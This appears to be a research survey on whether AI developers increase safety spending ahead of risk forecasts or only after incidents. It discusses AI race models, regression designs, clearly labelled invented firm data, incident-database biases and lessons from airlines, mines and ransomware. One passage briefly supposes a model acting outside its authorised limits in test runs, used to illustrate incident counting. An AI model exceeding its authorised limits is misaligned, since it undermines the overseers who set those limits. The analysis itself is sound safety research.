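A developer that spends more on safety may fall behind its competitors. In the spending model, competition acts like a higher price for safety. If every dollar spent on safety also loses the company a dollar's worth of competitive position, S* falls by 0.69/k, which exactly offsets the increase from a forecast that doubles the incident rate. A company could believe the forecast and still leave its budget unchanged because competition had increased.

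*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety level is highest wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

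If the n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level, s. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by 1/μ per unit of safety given up, and winning in place of a rival is worth se, where e is the enmity between teams. But lowering safety also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both equal to 1, that is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five.

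Better information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same values, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close. Capability evaluations could therefore reduce safety as well as improve it.

These results assume that only the winner's safety matters, that teams choose their safety level once, and that cutting safety always helps a team win. Teams therefore take all their precautions before any incident, so the model can explain why developers might take too few but not how they would respond to an incident. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents a later race model in which development takes many rounds. Safe development is slower and more expensive, but a setback hurts only the company that cut corners, which gives it a stronger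 reason to be careful than a shared disaster would.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a company's position in the race matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took their opponent's earlier choices into account, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A simplified game is weak evidence about companies with boards and lawyers, but the result suggests that leaders and laggards may respond differently to the same forecast.

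Companies are less certain to race when they can watch each other and change speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms risk disaster whenever the leader's capability exceeds a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, but the firms can sustain a slower pace, with the leader pausing until the threshold or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can be stable. A more alarming forecast might therefore lead both firms to slow down, but only once the expected danger passed a certain level.

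In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger. The models differ in what companies can do with the information. Armstrong and colleagues' teams cannot respond to each other after choosing, while a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down knowing that its rival will see it and may do the same. Fudenberg and Koh also show that both firms may never stop if news of a rival's stop arrives too slowly.

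Gan's scenario illustrates why a company could increase its safety budget and speed up its releases at the same time. Three competing labs put 5% of their computing into safety and 50% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If every lab had to put 25% into safety, the labs would also raise capability research to 75%, by taking computing away from serving customers. The risk would fall only to about 54%. Gan chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from company data.

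### Who pays for the damage

Competition can also encourage safety, if customers or the businesses that serve them suffer from accidents. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a developer that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice. The developer first decides how much to invest in safety and then bargains with each business over a fee. The businesses, which alone pay for accidents, can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

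A safer chatbot lowers a business's costs and helps it take sales from rivals, so the businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may invest less than that, because it recovers only part of the benefit through fees (a λ below 1 in the spending model).

Tsoy assumes that the businesses are similar, that none is driven out of the market, and that their errors are routine ones that more training data can reduce. He leaves out catastrophic risks. The form of his cost function also affects how much spending responds to news. With one plausible setting, doubling the cost of accidents raises the businesses' target level of safety by 41%, whereas in the exponential model it adds a fixed amount of money.

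A catastrophe may cause more damage than a company has the assets to pay for. Trout discusses such companies, which are called "judgment-proof". If a company worth $5 billion causes $50 billion of damage, λ is at most 10%. If a forecast then raises the possible damage to $100 billion, the company still cannot lose more than $5 billion, so λ falls to 5% and S* does not change. Forecasts of worse disasters may therefore not change safety spending at a company that one disaster would already bankrupt, but forecasts of more frequent disasters still would.

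Bankruptcy would also cost the owners their future profits. Trout cites a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the prospect of this loss can make a firm more careful than its assets alone would suggest, if accidents are the main threat to its survival. If weak profits are the greater threat, the firm takes less care than its assets alone would suggest. A developer that expects the government to rescue it has a further reason to spend less on safety.

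Insurance could make companies pay each year for a loss that may be far off. An insurer that believed a forecast might raise its premiums before any harm occurred and offer a discount for better safeguards. But insurance can also make companies careless, since the insurer will cover their losses. Trout concludes that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's inspections, conditions and pricing outweigh that effect. He recommends compulsory cover for catastrophic AI accidents because firms that could not pay the damages they owed have little reason to buy it. He works for an AI insurance company, although it did not fund the research. His argument covers only accidents, because a company cannot insure itself against its own deliberate wrongdoing.

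### What each explanation predicts

A company may anticipate some dangers and react to others. Each prediction below assumes that one kind of response dominates, with competition and the company's share of the damage held constant.

| | Anticipatory | Threshold | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | A revised forecast | An evaluation that finds a capability or cannot rule it out | An incident |
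| When spending rises | Before any model has the capability | After the test but before harm | After the incident |
| Size of the change | Larger for larger forecast revisions | A jump at the threshold and little change between thresholds | Larger for more costly or more public incidents |
| Response to an incident the company had expected | Small | Small, unless the incident shows that a test failed | Large |
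| Typical safeguards | Slow to build, or useful against several dangers | Those that the company's policy requires for that capability | Those that would have stopped the latest incident |
| Typical restraint | A slower schedule planned in advance | A model held back until its safeguards are ready | A pause or withdrawal after something goes wrong |
| A long period without incidents | Spending rises if forecasts worsen | Spending stays level until a test finds something | Spending levels off or falls |
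| Evidence against the explanation | Forecasts change sharply and spending does not | A model crosses a threshold and the company adds nothing | Spending rises substantially with no incident at the company or its rivals |

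## Which statistical tests can separate anticipation from reaction?

The explanations in the last table differ in what comes before a rise in safety spending. Economists usually test such differences with a regression, which estimates how much one quantity changes when another changes and the other variables in the equation stay the same. This regression would use a panel, a set of figures for several firms over several quarters. None of the leading developers appears to publish such figures, so the worked examples here use invented ones.

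### The regression

The equation for firm i in quarter t is:

Δs(i,t) = a(i) + c(t) + Σβ(j)·F(t−j) + Σγ(j)·I(i,t−j) + Σδ(j)·R(i,t−j) + θ·X(i,t) + e(i,t)

Each sum covers the current quarter and the four before it, so j runs from 0 to 4.

- Δs(i,t) is the change in the firm's safety share, in percentage points.
- a(i) is the firm's own average change, which allows for a company that raises its safety share every quarter whatever happens.
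- c(t) is the quarter effect, which covers anything that moved all firms equally in that quarter.
- F(t−j) is the forecast revision j quarters earlier, for example the number of years by which a forecaster brought a predicted date forward.
- I(i,t−j) is the number of incidents at the firm itself, and R(i,t−j) is the number at its rivals.
- X(i,t) stands for the controls, which are other possible reasons for a change: growth in total research spending, a funding round, a new law, or an evaluation in which the firm's model crossed a capability threshold.
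- e(i,t) is whatever the equation leaves unexplained.

The researcher estimates the Greek letters from the data. If β(0), β(1) and β(2) were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and the later βs were zero, a forecast that moved forward by one year would raise the average firm's safety share by a total of 0.6 points over three quarters.

The β coefficients should be positive if firms anticipate, and the γ coefficients should be positive if they react. The δ coefficients may also be positive for reactive firms, since a rival's accident is also a warning. If firms mainly follow thresholds, the coefficient on crossing a threshold should be positive, with β and γ close to zero.

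As in the spending model, a positive γ does not show that a firm ignored forecasts. A β close to zero would be better evidence against anticipation, but only if the estimate were precise. With few firms, the data could be too noisy to reveal an effect.

The same equation works for other outcomes, such as the number of days a firm delayed a release. These outcomes matter because a firm may show restraint without changing its safety share.

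### Why the equation uses forecast revisions

A firm that believes a forecast has already adjusted its budget to it, so only a revision is news.

Forecast levels also contain a trend that doesn't come from new information. If the forecast date stays at December 2030, the time remaining still falls from five years in December 2025 to four years in December 2026. Any two quantities that move steadily over time will look related. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that AI safety research grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 at the venues it studied. Recorded AI incidents also grew, from 149 in 2023 to 362 in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). Regressing one series on the other would give a close fit, but so would regressing either on almost anything else that grew in those years.

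Incidents can also be partly expected. If a firm expected two in a quarter and had five, only the extra three are news. Ramey (2011), in *Identifying Government Spending Shocks*, measured news about US government spending in this way for 1969 to 2008, subtracting the growth that professional forecasters had predicted one quarter earlier from the actual growth.

### A public forecast reaches every firm at once

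β cannot be estimated from the equation as it stands, because a public forecast is the same for every firm. If a forecaster brings a date forward by a year in the third quarter, F equals 1 for every firm in that quarter, and its effect cannot be separated from the quarter effect, which already covers everything that moved all firms together. Leaving out the quarter effects would be worse, because the estimate of β would then include the effects of any stock market boom, new law or impressive model release in the same three months.

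The usual solution is to compare firms that differ in their exposure to the same forecast. The researcher replaces F(t−j) with E(i)·F(t−j), where E(i) is firm i's exposure, for instance how close its models already are to the forecast capability.

Suppose a revised forecast has AI able to break into company networks a year earlier than expected. One firm's best model already completes 75% of the steps in a hacking test and another's completes 25%, so their exposure differs by 0.5. Over the next two quarters, the first firm's safety share rises by 1.5 points and the second's by 0.5. Dividing the 1-point difference by the 0.5 difference in exposure gives a β of 2. If both shares had risen by 1.5 points, β would have been zero, even if the forecast had caused the whole rise. An exposure design can show that more exposed firms respond more, but it cannot measure a response that all firms share.

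The researcher has to measure exposure before the forecast changes, because a firm's reaction could alter its exposure later. Exposed firms may also differ in other ways, since companies with the strongest models probably have more incidents, press coverage and money. The researcher can check whether exposed firms' safety shares were already diverging from other firms' before the forecast changed.

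A stronger test would be possible if firms reported their hacking and biology safety staff separately. Researchers could then check whether the hacking team grows more than the biology team after forecasts of AI hacking capability rise. The regression could include a separate effect for every firm in every quarter, which would remove the influence of funding rounds, new managers and general enthusiasm for safety. Researchers would still have to count hacking and biology incidents separately, because a hacking incident might have caused the same shift.

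A regression with quarter effects also cannot separate a firm's response to its own incidents (γ) from its response to rivals' incidents (δ). In any quarter, the two counts add up to the industry total, which is the same for every firm. The quarter effect accounts for that total, so a firm's own count then determines its rivals' count. The regression can therefore estimate only γ − δ, how much more a firm responds to its own incident than to a rival's. To estimate the two responses separately, a researcher could give more weight to incidents at rivals that sell similar products.

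### Six firms over eight quarters

A difference-in-differences estimate compares the change at firms that had an incident with the change at firms that did not. In this invented data set, firm A has an incident on the first day of the fifth quarter. The figures are safety shares in per cent, and the last column is the average for quarters 5 to 8 minus the average for quarters 1 to 4.

| Firm | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Change |
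|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 | +3.5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | +1.0 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 | +1.0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | +1.5 |
| E | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | +0.5 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | +1.0 |

A's safety share rose by 3.5 points, and the other five developers' shares rose by 1 point on average. The difference-in-differences estimate is 3.5 − 1.0 = 2.5 points. This is a fair measure of A's reaction if A's share would have changed as much as the others' without the incident, an assumption economists call parallel trends.

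The subtraction removes anything that changed spending equally at all six firms, including their response to a public forecast. If the other firms' extra point came from such a forecast, the method discards the anticipation and keeps only the reaction. A's incident may also have led the other firms to spend more. If it explains their whole increase, A's real reaction was 3.5 points and the estimate is too low.

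For each quarter, an event study compares the gap between A and the average of the others with the gap in the last quarter before the incident.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of B to F | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Gap between A and that average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Gap compared with Q4 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

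If A had reacted only to the incident, the last row would be zero in every quarter before it. But the gap widened by a point in the third quarter, two quarters too early to be a reaction.

### How surprising is 2.5 points?

With so few firms, the result could be a coincidence. A permutation test checks this by pretending that each firm in turn had the incident and repeating the calculation. For firm B, the change of 1.0 minus the average change of the other five, 1.5, gives −0.5. The six results are:

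- A: 2.5
- B: −0.5
- C: −0.5
- D: 0.1
- E: −1.1
- F: −0.5

The p-value is the proportion of these six results that are at least as large as A's. Only A's own result is that large, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they rule out chance. No reaction by A, even raising its safety share to 90%, could bring the p-value below 1/6, because A's own result always counts as one of the six.

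An ordinary regression on all 48 figures might give a much smaller p-value, but only because it treats a firm's eight quarterly figures as largely independent, when each depends heavily on the one before.

If two of the six firms had incidents at the same time, there would be 15 possible pairs, so the lowest possible p-value would be 1/15, or 0.067. With three affected firms it would be 1/20, or 0.05, provided the researcher had decided beforehand to look only for increases. With one affected firm, the industry would need 20 firms to reach 0.05.

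Incidents at different times help more. If one of the six firms had an incident in one year and another had one in a later year, there would be 36 combinations and the lowest p-value would be about 0.03. This works only if the first incident's effects had settled before the second occurred, which may not be the case in an industry where models change every few weeks.

A researcher could also pretend that the incident happened at a different time. If at least two quarters must remain on either side, firm A's incident could have started in any of five quarters. That gives 30 combinations of firm and date, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/30. But this assumes that an incident was equally likely in each of those quarters, which is doubtful if models were becoming more capable.

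### Following a response over time

A firm can move engineers in three weeks but may need a year to recruit specialists, so a single average can hide most of the response. Jordà (2005), in *Estimation and Inference of Impulse Responses by Local Projections*, proposed a simple way to trace a response over time. The researcher runs a separate regression for each horizon h, the number of quarters after the event:

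s(i,t+h) − s(i,t−1) = a(i) + c(t) + β·E(i)·F(t) + γ·I(i,t) + θ·X(i,t) + e(i,t)

All the coefficients can vary with the horizon, h. At h = 0 the regression measures the change in the quarter of the news, at h = 1 the change one quarter later, and so on. Plotting the estimates of γ against h shows how a reaction builds or fades, and plotting those of β shows the same for anticipation.

The older approach, a vector autoregression, fits one model of how several variables depend on their past values and then extrapolates it forward, so an error in the model can grow with each step. Jordà argued that local projections are less sensitive to such errors and need only standard regression software. However, local projections usually give noisier estimates.

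They also lose observations as the horizon h grows. The six firms give 42 usable observations at h = 0 but only 18 at h = 4, because the regression needs a figure from four quarters later. A's incident falls in the fifth quarter and the data end at the eighth, so the h = 4 regression would contain no incident. Two years of data would be too short to follow most hiring decisions.

### When spending rises before the incident

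Difference-in-differences normally assumes that an event has no effect before it happens. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation*, point out that this seems true by definition, because causes come before effects. An incident in May cannot have caused a budget increase in March, but the expectation of an incident could have. That expectation is a separate cause with its own date.

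Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, studied an early rise like firm A's. Some US states capped punitive damages, which reduced doctors' legal risk. The number of doctors in those states rose, but much of the increase came before the caps. Malani and Reif suggested that doctors might have seen the caps coming, since newspapers had discussed them years in advance. Economists would normally conclude instead that something else was attracting doctors, or that the states had adopted the caps because of changes in the number of doctors.

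The estimated effect depends on how a researcher interprets the early rise. When Malani and Reif ignored anticipation, they estimated that the caps increased the number of doctors by 1.1%. When they treated the early rise as anticipation, they estimated an increase of 1.5% to 2.6% after the caps and 0.9% to 1.9% in each of the two years before.

The invented firms show the same ambiguity. Before the incident, A was gaining on the others by about 0.4 points a quarter. If that trend would have continued anyway, it accounts for 1.6 of the 2.5 points and the reaction for 0.9. If A instead started preparing in the third quarter because it expected trouble, the fair baseline is the first two quarters, and against that baseline A gained 3 points on the others, 1 before the incident and 2 after it. The data fit either account, and Malani and Reif, who say that an early rise is "not proof of anticipation",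 offer no test that sharply separates the two.

A constant gap in safety spending between A and the other firms before the incident does not rule out anticipation either. If all six firms had expected incidents and prepared equally, the gap would have stayed the same, even though only A went on to have one. Malani and Reif describe an equivalent case, in which doctors in two states had the same expectations but only one state adopted a damages cap.

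Researchers often check whether the groups were moving in parallel before the event and proceed if they find no significant difference. *Pre-test with Caution* (Roth, 2022) uses simulations based on published studies to show that this check can be weak. Some differences in trend that the check would detect only half the time caused large errors in the estimated effect. In the worst case, the error was larger than the estimated effect, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 24% of the time. Roth also warns that groups can move in parallel until the event and then diverge because something else changed at the same time. For example, a developer might raise money in the same month as its incident.

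### Why "it came first" is not enough

Economists say that X "Granger-causes" Y if past values of X improve a prediction of Y that already uses Y's own past. The name is misleading when people act in anticipation. People buy sun cream before they go to the beach, so sales help predict how many people will be there the following week, but the sales don't cause the visits.

If many developers behaved like firm A, a Granger test would find that safety spending predicts incidents, and a careless reader might conclude that safety spending causes them. A reader might also wrongly conclude that spending is unrelated to incidents. If developers foresaw their incidents well enough to finish adjusting their budgets before each one occurred, incidents would not help to predict spending, even though fear of incidents was the only reason for it.

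Ramey used the test for a more suitable purpose, to check whether supposed news was really new. Standard models treated any government spending that past data could not predict as a surprise. She found that professional forecasts and her own list of war dates predicted these "surprises", so people had expected the big rises in military spending several quarters before the money appeared in the accounts.

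Ramey and her colleague Matthew Shapiro dated the news by reading old issues of *Business Week*. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. The magazine predicted more money for defence in its 1 July issue, and by August it expected defence spending to more than triple by 1952. In the case of Vietnam, the magazine was still discussing cuts in July 1964, and it did not change its forecasts after the naval clash in the Gulf of Tonkin that August. It changed them after an attack on a US Army barracks in February 1965, so Ramey and Shapiro dated the news to the first quarter of 1965, although a historian who knew how the war went might have chosen the Gulf of Tonkin.

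A study of AI developers could copy this method. Board papers or staff messages from the time would show when managers changed their expectations, which may not be when the most famous event happened. OpenAI's June 2025 prediction about its models' biological abilities is a rare public example of a developer's own expectation with a date attached.

Getting the date wrong can reverse a result, so timing errors are worth checking for, though they do not always matter. In a simulated economy in the working-paper version of *Identifying Government Spending Shocks*, government spending reduces consumption, but a model that gets the timing wrong shows consumption rising. Forni and Gambetti, in *Government Spending Shocks in Open Economy VARs*, found that the dollar rose after advance news of spending but fell after surprise spending, using professional forecasts to separate the two. But Mertens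 and Ravn, in *Measuring the Impact of Fiscal Policy in the Face of Anticipation*, allowed for anticipation in US data and found no evidence that it overturned earlier findings.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

As models improve, forecast dates can move earlier and both incidents and safety spending can rise, even if none of the three causes another. The regression should therefore control for the capability of each firm's best model. Forecasters also learn from developers, so a revision may reflect a model that the developer's managers saw months earlier. A cleaner test would use revisions unrelated to AI progress. If a forecaster corrected an error in its method and moved its date by a year, any response from exposed firms could not be due to a change in the technology.

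**More testing finds more incidents.** If a model acts outside its authorised limits in one of every 1,000 test runs, a firm that runs 2,000 tests a quarter will find about two incidents. If the firm spends more on safety and runs 10,000 tests, it will find about ten, though the model is no more dangerous. When the extra tests start in the same quarter as the extra spending, spending and incidents rise together, which looks like reaction, but when they start a quarter later, spending rises first, which looks like anticipation.

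Because a firm's testing budget affects how many incidents it finds, researchers can divide incidents by the number of test runs or count only incidents that outsiders discovered, which the budget influences less. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, made a similar correction for self-driving cars in California, where companies must report how far their cars drive. The number of incidents was roughly constant from late 2020 to late 2024, while the rate per million miles appeared to fall, though not by a statistically significant amount.

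Many incident databases rely on news reports, which can be a poor guide to what happened. Abraham and colleagues compared one such database with the collision reports that California requires within ten days. The database recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22, and the two series were only weakly correlated (0.12). Random errors in counting incidents would push the estimate of γ towards zero and make firms look less reactive than they are. But the errors are not entirely random, because journalists prefer dramatic cases, and managers may give those more attention too.

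**Late disclosure.** If a firm responds to an incident at once but the public record gives a later date, the response seems to have come first. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared the date when harm began with the date under which databases listed the incident. The median delay was 117 days, and a quarter of the delays were longer than 485 days. The study also checked whether companies had warned investors about a type of risk before an incident of that type. Using the listed date instead of the true starting date made another 106 incidents appear to have had a prior warning, because the companies had issued those warnings after the harm began but before the listed date.

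The best way to avoid counting a reaction as foresight is to record when the company learned of the incident. If that date is unknown, the researcher can leave out any spending changes between the start of the incident and its disclosure, although this loses data.

**Relabelled spending.** A firm under pressure after an incident may rename existing projects instead of starting new ones. *Safetywashing* notes that people often treat research as safety work by default when it comes from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher. Moving staff into a safety team could raise the safety share without changing what they do. To avoid counting such changes as new safety work, someone who does not know the incident dates should classify every project under rules written beforehand. A real expansion would also bring in new staff or chips, whereas relabelling would suddenly move existing work from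 one category to another.

### Evidence from AI companies' filings

Some recent research has linked AI companies' behaviour to incidents, but it measures what companies tell investors, not what they spend. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risk warnings that listed companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before and after each one. They used AI models to sort incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk and had a person check samples.

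Overall, the companies predicted their own incidents no better than chance. They had warned about the relevant type of risk before 45% of the incidents, added a warning only afterwards in 5%, and never mentioned it in the other half. Many of the warnings were very general. Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents in the same year, 1,000 times, and the shuffled data gave the same 45%. The warnings did favour some types of risk over others. They came before 62% of technical failures and security flaws, compared with 54% in the shuffled data, but before only 1% of harms to society such as disinformation, compared with 29%.

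The study also shows why shared news is hard to control for. Of the 972 times a company began to mention a type of AI risk, 94% came in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT's release. Only 6% came within a year after an incident of the same type at the same company. Incidents at other companies preceded 98% of them, but such incidents were so common that they would have preceded almost anything. In the regression, γ looks small, δ is impossible to estimate reliably, and the quarter effects account for most of the change. ChatGPT's release, which showed everyone at once what an existing system could do, was neither a forecast nor an incident.

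Safety spending may behave differently from disclosure, because a paragraph in a filing takes little work to write and can protect a company from lawsuits, while a safety team uses staff and chips that the company wants for other work. The study also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

Filings are also a poor source of incident dates. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) traced 307 incidents at 21 listed companies and found that only four were identified in a filing within a year. The few that appeared in filings in any form mostly had a visible financial cost or legal consequences.

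*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) studied how organisations responded to cases in an incident database. Such a sample can reveal reactions, but it leaves out safeguards that companies built before anything went wrong. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent" and notes that other safety-critical fields routinely forecast incidents. Such forecasts would give researchers an expected number of incidents to compare with the actual number, which they need in order to measure surprises.

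### The data a real test would need

Counting published papers would not be enough. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found 255 papers on safety and reliability from AI companies between January 2020 and March 2025. That is about 12 a quarter across all the companies, so one large project could greatly change a single firm's count.

A convincing test would need several years of the following:

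- quarterly safety investment for each firm, divided by type of danger and classified under fixed rules;
- the date on which managers approved each change;
- for each incident, when it began, when the company learned of it and who discovered it;
- the number of test runs, so that researchers can calculate incident rates;
- forecasts that the same source repeats at regular intervals for the same capability;
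- each firm's scores on relevant capability tests before every forecast revision, as a measure of exposure.

Regulators could supply some of the incident data these tests need. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) want the Securities and Exchange Commission to define which AI incidents matter to investors and to build on its 2023 rule for reporting cyberattacks. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries, including how they handle near misses. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a test gains most of its power from repeated events at different firms. Near misses would be especially useful because they are probably more common than disasters.

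Spending data would have to come from the developers, either through voluntary publication or through auditors with access to internal accounts. Auditors could run the regression on confidential figures and publish only the estimates.

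## What have other hazardous industries done before and after accidents?

Airlines, coal mines and nuclear plants have much longer safety records than AI developers, and thousands of ordinary companies have had their data stolen. Researchers have used these records to study how firms, and the rest of their industry, respond after an accident. Most of these studies measure whether accidents became rarer, and only the research on data breaches comes close to measuring spending.

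### Airlines

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. In US aviation, an accident kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft, and an incident is a lesser event that affects or could affect safety. The study calculated each airline's yearly rate of accidents and incidents, which averaged about four per 100,000 departures. It used a regression to estimate how that rate depended on the airline's accidents and incidents over the previous three years, controlling for its size, age and profits.

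Airlines that had experienced more of these events had slightly lower rates afterwards. Each additional recent event lowered the rate by 0.04 per 100,000 departures, or about 1% of the average. The variety of causes mattered more. Airlines whose recent events had one standard deviation more variety in their causes had about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures.

An airline executive gave the researchers an example of why variety might help. One of his company's pilots had an accident after deciding not to de-ice his plane. Within a year, a maintenance crew forgot to replace the covers on another plane's engines, which lost their oil in flight. The company looked at the two accidents together and noticed that its emphasis on leaving on time had made everyone hurry. It could otherwise have blamed the pilot for the first and the mechanics for the second.

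It is less clear whether airlines also learned from each other. Airlines that flew only a few types of aircraft improved after varied accidents of their own. Airlines with mixed fleets did not benefit from this variety, but their accident rates fell as the whole industry gained experience. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that mixed-fleet airlines may have departments that analyse industry data and may face more pressure from regulators. But they measured industry experience by the total miles all airlines had flown, so better aircraft or stricter rules could also explain the improvement. Even specific warnings do not always spread between airlines. British Airways recommended a change to Concorde's water deflector in 1995, and Air France had not made it when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000.

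This is only indirect evidence about safety investment, because an airline can have fewer accidents without spending more. An airline also tends to have fewer accidents after an unusually unlucky year, even if it has learned nothing. The researchers chose the three-year window and the lower weight on older events themselves, so their results do not show how quickly an airline forgets.

### Coal mines

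Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, looked at fatal accidents in US coal mines from 1983 to 2006. His data covered 938 fatal accidents at 20,864 mines, according to a summary from BYU, his university. He estimated how the risk of a fatal accident changed after earlier accidents:

| Earlier accident | Change in the risk of a fatal accident | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal, at the same mine | About 85% lower | Two years, then faded and disappeared after about five |
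| Minor, at the same mine | 7% lower | One year |
| Fatal, at another US mine | 2.5% to 3% lower | Grew stronger after a few years, then faded |

Mines therefore responded to other mines' experience, but much more strongly to their own. Madsen thinks tighter regulation probably explains why the effect on other mines later grew.

A small effect on every mine can still prevent more deaths than a large effect on one. The industry had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5% reduction would prevent roughly one. A typical mine has a fatal accident only once in 250 years, so lowering its risk by 85% would prevent about 0.003 accidents a year. These rough calculations take the percentages at face value, but they suggest that an industry loses most of the benefit of an accident's lessons if only the site where it happened applies them.

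Madsen was surprised that mines were as dangerous five years after an accident as they had been before it. In the learning model, five years without an accident would undo only about half of the rise in expected risk. He pointed to staff turnover, which was 37% a year in mining. If everyone were equally likely to leave, only 40% of the people who worked at a mine during an accident would still be there after two years, and 10% after five. Rapid growth can also reduce the share of staff with that experience. Anthropic has grown so fast that at least three in five of its employees in September 2026 had joined within the previous year.

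Madsen's data could not show why the mines became safer. The owners may have bought better equipment, inspectors may have visited more often, or miners may have followed existing procedures more carefully. More careful work may cost little, so a similar improvement at an AI developer might not change its safety share.

### Why near misses can make people less careful

Minor accidents are much more common than deaths, so mine operators could learn a lot from them with little harm to workers. But the operators learned little from them, which fits with psychological research on near misses.

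Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed, or succeeded only through luck, depending on the version of the story. Participants judged the outcome more than the decision. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both clearly higher than the manager whose mission failed.

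In a second set of experiments, people chose between a safer and a riskier option. Everyone saw data about failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this was sensible, since a system that keeps surviving trouble may be sturdier than it looked. They concluded that knowing about the near misses made the danger feel smaller, without necessarily lowering people's estimate of the probability of failure. If managers at an AI company react the same way, they could become more willing to take risks while the company's written risk estimates stay the same.

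The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, examined responses to hazards such as hurricanes and storms near oil rigs. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect. For example, if a storm turns away just before reaching an oil rig, the owner can conclude either that the rig is safe where it is or that it escaped only by luck.

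Experiments like these test how individuals judge imagined situations. A real company can investigate a near miss, and its engineers can argue with a manager who wants to treat it as a success. But the results are a reason not to assume that near misses raise safety spending. In the regression from the previous section, near misses could have a negative γ while accidents had a positive one, and counting them together could hide both effects.

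### Data breaches and ransomware

Information security is the closest match to AI safety among these industries. Both deal with software and with attackers who adapt, and in both, customers bear part of the damage. Firms can also buy protection before anything goes wrong, but many buy little. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) used a database of the technology installed at business sites. US government guidance recommends products for five functions: identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering afterwards. In 2022, only 2% of sites had products for all five, although the database may have missed some products.

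The study compared 102 US organisations that suffered ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 that had not reported one, matched by industry and number of employees. In a ransomware attack, criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment to restore them. To find out what an attack changes, the study compared the organisations' security products in 2018 and 2022. The last column shows the difference-in-differences estimate.

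| Average per organisation | Attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 | Not attacked, 2022 | Extra increase after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions covered, out of 5 | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 | 0.47 |
| Core product types covered, out of 4 | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 0.64 |
| Number of security products | 2.43 | 6.51 | 2.46 | 5.11 | 1.51 |

The first two increases are statistically significant, but the increase in the number of products is not. The average number of products also rose by 2.65 at organisations that were not attacked, about two-thirds of the increase at those that were. Looking only at the victims would therefore have meant attributing the whole increase to the attacks. Some of the shared increase may come from changes in how the database classified products.

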